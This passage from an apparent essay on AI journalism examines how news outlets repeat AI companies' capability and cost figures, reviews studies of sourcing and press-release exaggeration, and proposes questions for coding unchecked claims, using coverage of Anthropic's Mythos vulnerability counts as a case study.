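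The best-known cost figure in AI news came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model it said matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) summarises the news as most readers probably remember it: R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition against o1's 79.2%, and DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training. The competition has 30 questions, so the two models were less than a fifth of a question apart, effectively a tie.

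The score and the cost belong to different models. DeepSeek had published the cost in December 2024, in its technical report on V3, the model from which it then built R1. It arrived at the figure by multiplying the time its chips had run by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, uses an assumed rental price for the chips instead of their purchase price, and cannot include the further training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what the computing for one successful training run would cost somebody who already knew what to do, but it is little help in estimating what a company would have to spend to get to that point. The phrase "less than $6 million on training" omits all these conditions,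 as does Pardasani and Singh's paper on unverified claims.

On 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, one of the largest one-day losses in American stock market history. Pardasani and Singh write that DeepSeek's claims triggered the panic, but their study is about whether AI models grade an answer differently when they know which model wrote it, and it contains no analysis of the market.

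The cost figure could plausibly have lowered Nvidia's share price. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, and they might buy fewer if a leading model needs only $6 million worth of computing. But the figure was probably not the sole cause, because it had been public for a month before the shares fell. The new developments in late January were R1 itself, the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app in the United States, and a wave of news stories that paired a low cost with a high score. Another part of the story was that a Chinese company had done this despite American restrictions on chip exports.

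Cheaper training does not clearly mean lower demand for chips. If AI becomes cheaper, more people may use it, and running the models also takes chips. Traders who fully understood DeepSeek's cost calculation could therefore have either bought or sold on it. This makes Nvidia's fall good evidence that the DeepSeek news as a whole moved investors, but weak evidence of the effect of the $5.576 million figure alone. Separating the two would require comparing Nvidia's minute-by-minute share price with the times at which particular claims reached traders, and even that would be difficult because the claims arrived together over a weekend.

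### Who paid for the questions

A score can also depend on who has seen the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Most people learned of the funding in January 2025, after a complaint that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known about it. Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to much of the set, including solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on it, and said it should have been more open.

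Reporters who covered o3's score in December were treating FrontierMath as an outside test, although OpenAI had paid for it and could look up many of the answers. This does not show that OpenAI used the problems improperly.

Money from AI companies does not in itself disqualify a benchmark. ARC Prize also takes it, but it announced in November 2025, four months before ARC-AGI-3 came out, that five AI labs had become sponsors of the benchmark. It also gives sponsors no access to the hidden games. A panel of academics reviews its methods, though not each individual result.

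### Reading a score

FrontierMath was in the news again in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 of the benchmark. To interpret that sentence, or any like it, a reader needs to know five things:

- **What the percentage measures.** It may be the share of problems solved or, as on ARC-AGI-3, a comparison with how efficiently people play.
- **The test setup.** This includes the tools, the memory and the level of reasoning effort, and whether customers can buy that combination.
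- **The number of attempts.** An average over many runs, a single run and the best of six are different kinds of number.
- **The terms of the comparison.** The older or rival model should have taken the same tasks with an equivalent setup.
- **Who ran the test, who paid for it and who had seen the questions.** Independent testers with hidden questions give the strongest evidence.

AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist based on more than 50 articles in five major publications, lists performance numbers without caveats as a pitfall, but acknowledges that news articles seldom have space to explain how such numbers arise. Reporters can still give the most important conditions in one sentence. For example, in tests by the benchmark's maker, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's own memory features and 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude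 Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

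## Who supplies the information in AI news

To summarize in one sentence the conditions under which a model earned its score, a reporter needs someone to explain them before the deadline. On launch day that person usually works for the model's developer, which has the figures, the staff who produced them and a press office that answers quickly. Outside researchers may not have used the model yet.

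### From announcement to article

Before a big launch, an AI company may brief selected reporters or send them a draft announcement under an *embargo*, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time. An embargo can make a story more accurate by giving reporters time to read a technical report they might otherwise only skim. But the company chooses who gets the extra time, and the terms may stop reporters from showing the draft to an outside expert.

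A company can also change a draft after reporters have worked from it, as OpenAI did before launching GPT-6 Astra. Reporters who wrote their stories early and didn't recheck the draft would have printed a score that OpenAI had already replaced.

A reporter at Spitfire News describes hearing from a friend about an OpenAI briefing for New York media, mainly people at mainstream outlets, and deciding to get in uninvited. The reporter had been to many such events and remembers them as sales talks with an open bar and lobster rolls. The account is openly hostile, but the guest list matters because outlets that aren't on it have to work from the public announcement or from the stories of outlets that are.

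Companies also decide who gets an interview. Interviews can produce claims that the company never put in writing, such as the "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities in Axios' Mythos story, so there is no document to check them against. Reporters may also fear losing access. According to Prospect's *Why AI companies don't want journalism to exist* (2025), OpenAI let the journalist Karen Hao work inside the company to write a profile, then barred Hao from returning. Hao told The Nerve that being cut off was alarming at the time because Hao was young and "didn't really understand the game of access journalism". Hao's interviewer thought it was probably the best thing that could have happened, since technology companies give reporters information in return for favourable stories. Hao later wrote a book about OpenAI. Nobody knows how many reporters have softened a story to keep a contact, because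 those who did have no reason to admit it.

Most reporters get neither a briefing nor an interview, and they rely heavily on press releases. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, draws on interviews with British technology journalists from around 2019. One estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Several at tabloids and online-only outlets had to meet traffic targets, which gave them a reason to stay with subjects that had drawn readers before.

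Some of these journalists also admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, which a tabloid reporter called "basically bridging the line with stealing". As a result, a remark an executive made to one journalist can appear in a dozen articles by reporters who never spoke to the executive. Wire stories, like the Reuters one about Mythos, spread a company's words even further, though openly and by agreement. Newsrooms that buy these stories seldom redo the reporting.

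Speed makes these problems worse. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that even a day's delay can hurt a story. Porto's main complaint is that by the time reporters could find out whether a product worked, they have moved on to the next launch. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic added that journalists tend to flock to whatever fills their social media feeds, which helps explain why different outlets run such similar stories.

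Many reporters who write these stories do not specialise in technology. The reporter Cade Metz compares AI to the early internet in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), saying that it "suddenly becomes part of everyone's beat". For a health or education reporter who has to explain a benchmark by the evening, the company's spokesperson is often the easiest expert to reach.

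### Who gets quoted

The oldest counts of sources in AI news predate the public prominence of today's frontier labs. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Companies' products, announcements and initiatives prompted nearly 60% of the articles, on subjects from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. People from industry made up 33% of the unique sources, and academics 17%.

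The second figure changed from a share of sources to a share of articles when the institute summarised it. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a news item on the institute's own website, gives 33% as the share of *articles* based on industry sources. The two measures differ because one article can quote several people. If a research centre can blur its own statistic in a summary, a reporter might do the same with a company's.

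Many of the academics who appear in AI news have ties to industry. The Reuters Institute searched 114 news outlets, over almost four decades up to September 2019, for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars accounted for 76.9% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, and more than half of the 300 never appeared at all. Scholars with ties to industry made up 16% of the group and had 18.3% of the academic citations, but received 64.8% of the mentions. How often other researchers cited a scholar did not predict how often journalists named that scholar.

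These scholars may have been hired because they were already famous, rather than becoming famous through company press offices. The Reuters Institute acknowledges this possibility, and technology companies were hiring prominent academics at the time. A British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Either way, a reader who sees a university title in an article can't assume that its holder is independent of the companies.

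The Canadian study *Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2023) draws on 7,244 articles published between 2012 and 2021 in five French- and English-language publications, and on interviews with 14 journalists. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. One journalist's impression was that the press presents new technology in a "wow" manner 90% of the time.

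Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) also used software to pick out people's names for *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came up nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most cited critical voice, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions. One journalist explained the preference by asking who could be better placed to discuss AI than "the one who is actually making it".

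The reasoning is sensible for questions about how a model works but poor for questions about how good it is. Still, the evidence of reliance on a few experts is a little weaker than it looks. The 344 articles that name Bengio are under 5% of the total, and the software counted names, so an article that mentioned him in passing counted as much as one built on an interview.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports the highest share of industry voices, in New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, as did 61% of those mentioned, while 3.5% came from civil society organisations. The 67% doesn't show that industry's share has doubled from the British 33%, because the two studies cover different countries and outlets, and Brennen and Nielsen counted unique sources while Barakat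 counted people quoted. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles in the sample, and at least one of them, about a lawsuit brought by the social network X, had little to do with what AI can do.

Working in commercial technology is also only a rough indicator of bias. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, for example, would count as industry in Barakat's tally, even though he has picked apart Anthropic's vulnerability counts. The Times called people from industry "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which Barakat takes as a sign that the newspaper treats insiders as the real authorities. That may be so, but in coverage of a capability claim, the label "outside" is useful because readers learn from it that the speaker doesn't work for the company.

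The label "AI" may have changed whom reporters quote. *AI hype in journalism*, the introduction to a collection of studies on the subject, notes that reporters covering automation used to quote government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once the same kind of story became about AI. News organisations have also applied the label to their own work. The Associated Press, for instance, rebranded existing automation projects as "AI".

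### Invested sources and favourable coverage

The important question about anyone quoted on a capability claim is whether they have a stake in the product. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, call a source *invested* if they develop, sell or otherwise have a stake in the AI product that the story discusses. An invested source can be a university researcher as well as a chief executive.

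Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. The Wall Street Journal ran 100 of them, The New York Times 60 and The Washington Post 48. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whom it cited and whether it mainly stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks. The students agreed closely on a test set, so the results don't depend on one person's reading.

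| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% | 17.1% |
| All articles | 208 | 45.7% | 37.0% | 17.3% |

Four out of five articles cited at least one invested source, and a quarter cited only invested sources. The choice of sources was strongly linked to tone, with a gap of 25 percentage points between articles that cited only invested sources and those that also cited others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide in samples of this size.

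The link is only an association, however, and the choice of sources probably explains only part of it. A story about a new product will usually quote the company that made it and describe what the product does, which coders tend to record as a benefit. A story about biased software or a researcher's dismissal will quote critics and describe harms. In both cases the subject influences both the sources and the tone, so adding an outside expert to the product story might have changed its tone only slightly. Reporters who have already decided to write a critical piece will also look for critics.

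The 12.2% group combines articles that quoted only uninvolved people with articles that cited nobody. The sample also included opinion pieces, such as one in The Washington Post by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two former leaders of Google's ethical AI team. Columnists who criticize the industry don't need to quote it, so some of the gap between 71% and 12% is probably a difference between news reports and commentary.

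Differences between the newspapers explain less. The Wall Street Journal stressed benefits in 58% of its articles, The New York Times in 38% and The Washington Post in 29%. If tone depended only on the newspaper, the share for any group of articles sorted by source should fall roughly between 29% and 58%. It was 71% for articles with only invested sources and 12% for articles with none, so tone depended on something besides the newspaper.

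Eleven articles quoted only interested parties but still stressed the costs, the clearest sign that sources don't dictate tone. On a close reading, Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% at The New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal. A reporter who knows the subject can apparently provide some of the criticism an outside expert would, at least when an editor allows it.

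Articles that cited experts not associated with a company stressed benefits nearly as often (43%) as articles that cited business people (51%). Vicsek and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers talking about systems they were building themselves. Articles that cited politicians or officials were much more critical, with 14% stressing benefits, and only one of the eight that cited activists did so. These groups overlap because an article could cite several kinds of people.

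To learn the effect of sourcing alone, researchers would have to compare articles about the same announcement, some with an outside expert and some without.

### Is the coverage hype?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen uses the British and Canadian findings to argue more broadly that coverage follows industry's lead and often accepts its claims at face value. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and others, which, like Sanguinetti's, found mostly positive coverage with an economic focus. But this research mostly measured topics, sources and tone, so Nielsen's conclusion that reporters often accept claims at face value is a plausible inference.

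People in the technology industry often complain of the opposite. In the same article, Nielsen reports that several computer scientists privately describe coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, and that the researcher Zachary Lipton once called it "sensationalised crap". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, writes of an "AI panic" in which journalists give more attention to the possible extinction of humanity than to present harms.

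Vicsek and colleagues tested whether the press was hyping AI and found little evidence that it was. They defined a period of hype as one with both extravagant language about what AI will achieve and a rise in the number of articles. The year they studied met neither condition. Most articles mentioned neither extravagant promises nor failed ones. Among those that did, disappointment was more common than hype, as in a New York Times article about how IBM's Watson had fallen short of the grand plans for it. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable of the three newspapers, but it promoted hype no more strongly than the others and ran articles attacking it. Extravagant language, where it appeared, often took up a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product.

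That last finding matters most for capability claims because it suggests that a calm article may still include an excited sentence from the company. The study is limited as evidence about coverage today, though. The year it covers ended during a lull in AI coverage, months before ChatGPT appeared, and the three newspapers are probably more critical than most. Vicsek and colleagues say the results may not hold for other outlets or later years.

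A second study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. It too found less hype than critics had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Journalists in all three papers wrote about uncertainty and about struggles for power between companies, governments and citizens, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. Magalhães and Smit were troubled that the papers treated AI's arrival as inevitable and only its course as open. Magalhães argues that this serves the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more room to people who want to resist the technology. That is partly a political judgment, and someone who thinks AI's spread is hard to avoid could call the same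 articles realistic.

Much of the disagreement is about whether alarm counts as hype. Vicsek and colleagues counted only extravagant optimism, but suggest that later studies add "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with catastrophic consequences. Dandurand and colleagues go further and treat the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which Bengio signed, as a way of promoting "responsible AI". On that reading, praise and warnings from the same computer scientist are both publicity, so it is hard to think of anything Bengio could have said that would count against the theory.

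Funding for AI coverage can also come from AI's critics. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes fellowships, run by the organisation Tarbell, that placed early-career reporters with Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company. Supporters of faster AI development accuse the newsrooms of accepting free labour from an interested party. People familiar with the arrangement respond that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Neither side has offered a comparison of the fellows' articles with their colleagues' to test whether the funding affects coverage.

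The Mythos story would be hard to classify under any of these schemes. A coder following Vicsek and colleagues' rules would probably mark a report on a model too dangerous to release as stressing costs, and would find the company that built it among the sources. Yet potential customers could read the same warning as evidence of how capable the model is. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whose interests such an article serves, and the 21% of articles that relied on invested sources and still stressed costs might look less independent if their subject had been a company's own warning.

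## How often company figures go unchecked

As of December 2026, no published study seems to give the share of news reports that repeat an AI company's capability figure without checking it. Schneier complained in June that many outlets had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but he did not count them, and he gave no evidence for his own assertion that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher cited by Straight Arrow News, has noticed a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, but he did not put a number on it.

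Vicsek and colleagues came closest to measuring the problem, but their coders did not distinguish possible benefits of AI from certain ones. They marked a benefit as present unless the article called it unlikely. Under that rule, "the model estimates that 6,202 flaws are severe" and "the model found 6,202 severe flaws" would get the same code.

### Copying and checking in British newspapers

The nearest measurement is twenty years old and does not concern AI. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) examined all 2,207 domestic news items that five British newspapers (the Guardian, The Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail) printed in two separate weeks of spring 2006. They looked for a press release or news agency report behind each item.

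Newspapers reproduced agency copy almost word for word in 30% of the items and relied largely on it in another 19%, although only 1% named an agency as the source. When the researchers also counted press releases and other outlets' stories, 60% of the items came wholly or mainly from ready-made material. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy, so the press releases had probably reached the newspapers through an agency. Reporters at the Press Association, the main domestic agency, complained of writing up to ten stories a day.

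A newspaper can copy a press release and still check it, so Lewis and colleagues also looked at 112 articles based on a specific factual claim. They found no corroboration in 70% of these, brief corroboration in 18% and thorough corroboration in 12%. One Daily Mail story took a liver expert's warning about British drinking from a medical society's press release and clearly attributed it, but cited no other source. A Daily Telegraph story about an official report on burying nuclear waste also cited two academic sources.

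The 70% figure is the best available estimate of how often claims go unchecked in the general press, but it rests on 112 articles from two weeks. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 61% to 78%. The researchers also saw only the published articles, so a reporter who called an expert but didn't mention it in the story would count as not having checked.

Broadcasters did better than newspapers at questioning company research. When the online finance company Easymoney promoted its new mortgages with research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, newspapers repeated the press release fairly uncritically. BBC radio's Today programme put the company's owner on air with a psychologist who attacked the research. A company that announces an AI model alongside its own test results is using research to promote a product in much the same way.

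### Health research, press releases and news

Health news offers a better test of where overstatement begins, because researchers can compare each story with a scientific paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted as exaggerated any statement that went further than the peer-reviewed paper. In a typical case, a paper finds a correlation between wine and a disease, and the press release claims that wine causes the disease.

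Of the releases, 33% overstated a correlation in this way. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015, and this time two people independently coded everything. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

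| Type of exaggeration | 2014 study, release exaggerated | 2014 study, release accurate | 2019 study, release exaggerated | 2019 study, release accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for causal claims is solid, since it barely changed between the two studies. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as common. Sumner and colleagues report this as 20 times higher odds, which is easy to misread. Odds compare the stories that exaggerate with those that don't, 81 to 19 in the first group and 18 to 82 in the second.

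The result for advice disappeared, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. Coders had to record advice as exaggerated if the paper did not contain it. If a study linked chocolate to less disease, for example, a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much of it would count as exaggeration. Anyone who codes AI news will have similar trouble defining words like "checked".

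Both studies are observational, so part of the link may arise because some findings tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Still, cautious releases seem to produce cautious news. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of medical news on a German journal's website, cites earlier work in which newspapers mentioned a study's limitations and absolute numbers more often when the press release had done so. Caution also did not clearly reduce coverage. In the 2014 study, 69% of releases with a caveat about cause got into the news, against 51% of those without, although caveats were so rare that the gap may be due to chance. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that journalists picked up exaggerated releases 1.5 times as often, which gives some support to press officers who fear that caveats lose readers.

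Measuring overstatement may also have helped reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in overstated releases after the earlier research appeared, though other things may have contributed.

### From universities to AI labs

Reporters covering AI probably also tend to state claims about as strongly as the document they are working from. The percentages do not apply to AI, because an AI company's figure seldom has a peer-reviewed paper behind it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparisons between models have largely moved from the reviewed literature to press releases and company blog posts, where the companies choose which benchmarks to highlight.

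Exaggerated claims about AI are easy to catch when there is a paper to check them against. In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, announced that ten minutes of using AI "erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, describes how the biologist Carl Bergstrom used the study itself to rebut the claim. Volunteers had worked on fractions and reading questions with AI for ten minutes, lost access to it, and then given up sooner than people who never had it. Bergstrom compared this to handing someone a shovel and taking it away halfway through digging.

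When Anthropic announces a count of vulnerabilities, Anthropic also writes the fuller document behind the announcement. A coder can compare a news story with that document to see whether the story claimed more than the company did, but the comparison won't show whether the company's figure was right.

Copying between news organisations is also harder to trace than it was in 2006. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared English-language articles from STA, the Slovenian Press Agency, with those of 15 foreign agencies publishing in seven languages. About 52% of STA's news shared content with the foreign agencies, but mostly through summary and paraphrase, so a search for identical sentences would miss much of it. Agencies reused passages from the end of an article less often than those from the beginning or middle. Journalists may likewise reuse a caveat less often if it comes in the last paragraph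 of a company's post.

### Five questions for an article

To measure unchecked repetition, coders need questions that two people would answer in the same way. AI as Normal Technology already lists company statements used without adequate context as a pitfall, and these five questions turn that fault into something a coder can count:

1. Does the article attribute the figure to the company?
2. Does it give the figure's basis, such as who or what produced it and how many cases a person had examined?
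3. Does it quote an independent assessor of that figure?
4. If nobody independent has assessed the figure, does the article say so?
5. Does it report outcomes, such as how many of the flaws maintainers had patched?

*Unchecked repetition* means reporting a company's figure without giving its basis, an independent assessment of it, or a statement that no such assessment exists. Attributing the figure to the company is not enough, as the Reuters sentence about Mythos showed. The definition leaves out outcomes because there may be none to report on the day of an announcement. A story that repeats the company's own explanation of its figure doesn't count as unchecked, so this definition would produce a lower rate than one that required an outside opinion.

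Coders should apply the questions to each figure separately, because one article may explain one number well and another not at all.

### Three reports of the 22 May update

Three reports on Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing show how the questions work: one from The Hacker News, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), and Ticong's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026) in eWeek. They are a convenience sample of technology-site articles that turn up in a web search for the update and that anyone can read in full. None comes from a general newspaper, so the result should not be read as an estimate of how often the press checks company figures.

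The update's two main counts were the partners' ten thousand severe vulnerabilities and the 6,202 findings in open-source software that the model itself had estimated to be severe.

| Question | 10,000, in The Hacker News and Help Net Security | 6,202, in The Hacker News | 6,202, in Help Net Security | 6,202, in eWeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to the company? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basis given? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
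| Independent assessor of the figure? | No | No | No | No |
| Lack of assessment stated? | No | No | No | No |
| Outcomes reported? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The Hacker News merged the two counts by following the ten thousand figure with "Of these vulnerabilities, 6,202", as if the open-source findings were part of the partners' total. The mistake was easy to make because the opening lines of Anthropic's update credited the ten thousand to the company and its partners together.

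The Hacker News then wrote that analysis of the 6,202 severe findings had shown 1,726 to be real. The 1,726 figure comes from Anthropic's dashboard and covers flaws of every severity. A reader who divides 1,726 by 6,202 will conclude that 28% of the severe findings were real, but reviewers had examined only 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% of those real. The error made Mythos Preview look much worse than the evidence did, so poor checking doesn't always favour the company.

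The article did quote an outside party, the security firm XBOW, which called Mythos Preview "a major advance". Anthropic had also cited XBOW, but with different words, so the reporter apparently used XBOW's own account. The table has "No" in that row because XBOW had assessed the model, not the count. A coder who scored the whole article at once would probably have written "Yes".

Help Net Security kept the counts separate but dropped the word "estimates", writing that 6,202 of the issues "were" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It reported that reviewers had validated more than 90% of the issues they assessed, but left out that they had confirmed only 62.4% as severe. The text gave no total for patches, but the article included an image of Anthropic's dashboard, so coders would need a rule for figures that appear only in images.

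Ticong's report in eWeek was the most careful. It kept the word "estimated", gave both review results, and described the 3,900 as a projection that depended on current rates holding. It also reported that maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 severe flaws and explained why the number was low. Whether by choice or not, it left out the ten thousand, which was the figure with the least evidence behind it. It quoted nobody outside Anthropic.

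Both articles that cited the figure of ten thousand did so without checking it. Their reporters could not have explained its basis, because Anthropic had not published one, but they could have added a clause saying that nobody outside the project had verified it.

Other coverage shows how the errors spread. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) placed all ten thousand in open-source projects and called them CVEs, as if they were already in the public catalogue. Its summary contrasted them with 97 patches, but those patches were for Anthropic's 1,596 open-source reports. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, published by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, gave the same sequence of figures as The Hacker News, including the mismatched 1,726. Two people reading Anthropic's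 post separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so one text probably derives from the other, or both from a third.

Two other reports had better openings. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, attributed the figure of ten thousand to Anthropic and immediately added that the breakdown mattered more. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, on a South African business technology site, correctly credited the partners. However, Davison's description of the project as a "collaborative effort to secure the world's most important software" differs from Anthropic's own by one word, a kind of borrowing that Lewis and colleagues found to be widespread in 2006.

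The same questions apply to a critic's figures. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed flaws among 37,966 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) took up that contrast in the trade press. But Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to maintainers, so they could hardly have fixed them, and its dashboard showed nearly three times as many patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German report, did compare VulnCheck's count with the dashboard, and concluded that part of the criticism held and part relied on a reading the numbers didn't support.

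### What a real rate would need

The three articles contain five reports of a main count, and two of the five are unchecked. That is 40%, with a 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) of about 12% to 77%. Even that interval assumes a random sample, which this was not.

With 30 articles, 12 of them unchecked, the estimate would again be 40%, with an interval of roughly 25% to 58%. A researcher could not tell from this whether unchecked repetition was the habit of a quarter of the press or of more than half. To get within five percentage points either way, the usual formula gives

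1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 369 articles

These articles would have to be independent, and news articles often aren't. Stories from the same press release resemble each other, so Bratton and colleagues used a statistical method that gives less weight to each story in a cluster. Suppose the 30 articles covered ten announcements, three articles each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They would be as informative as 15 independent articles, and the interval would widen to about 20% to 64%. With the same clustering, a margin of error of five points would require about 740 articles.

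The sample should also cover many announcements, because a single launch such as Mythos attracts enough coverage that it could dominate the results. The health researchers had a similar problem with universities that issued far more releases than others, so they drew at most ten releases at random from each university in each period. A study of AI news could cap the number of articles per announcement and draw them at random from a press database, with general newspapers as a separate group.

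Researchers need to decide in advance how to count wire stories. If twenty newspapers print the same Reuters report, a study of newsroom behavior should count it once, while a study of what readers see should count it twenty times, preferably weighted by readership. The two methods could produce very different rates of unchecked figures, each correct for the question it addresses.

Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each press release with its paper and news stories, or about 1,600 hours for all 462. Coders of AI news could save time by reading a company's document once and using it for many articles. But they would have to decide in advance whether firms the company pays count as independent, and two coders would have to code each article separately.

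## Corrections, and doubts that proved wrong

After a story repeats a company's figure on launch day, other people continue to test the claim. Outside experts compare it with what they know of the field, government evaluators run the model on their own tasks, rival companies try to match the result, and reporters return to the subject. With Mythos, all of these checks came later than the first stories.

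Those stories appeared with the announcement on 7 April, and American software shares had fallen by 9 April. By 17 April the security company AISLE had tested whether smaller models could find the same flaws. Reuters returned to the subject 43 days after the announcement, and Anthropic published its first large set of human reviews two days after that. Maintainers were still sending out patches seven months after the announcement. The people who could examine the flaws themselves took the longest, so early judgments, for and against, relied mostly on what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

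Government evaluators use the model themselves, so they don't have to take a company's word for how it performs on their tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview. But to confirm a count of thousands, evaluators would need the secret reports or long scans of their own.

Rival companies are less independent sources. Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that its own GPT-5.4-Cyber was also too dangerous to release to the public, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a 17 April essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security. The statement made Anthropic's claim more plausible, but OpenAI had the same commercial reasons to make such a claim.

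### The Reuters analysis of 20 May

AJ Vicens interviewed security specialists for Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), and some of them thought the response to Mythos had been overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but saw a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". An unnamed researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said most threats still didn't rely on AI.

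Vicens also reported evidence that supported the early fears. Banks were working to fix scores of weaknesses. On 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. The researcher with early access said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes such work easier for less skilled people. Vicens wrote that the fears were "looking overstated", but the headline left out "looking".

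The article corrected a fear about the consequences of Mythos. Nobody quoted in it disputed that the model could find vulnerabilities or assessed the figure of "thousands". Thomas Friedman had expressed the fear in a New York Times column, which Cal Newport's sceptical April blog post, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes at length. Friedman wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack major infrastructure. Only about 50 organisations had the model in May, so a quiet month couldn't show whether he was right about what would happen if everybody had it.

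By autumn, Anthropic's original claim looked stronger than it had in April, because maintainers had patched hundreds of the flaws it reported. Most of its reports still had no patch, though, so the evidence doesn't confirm everything the company's admirers said in the spring.

### The small models and the eight correct answers

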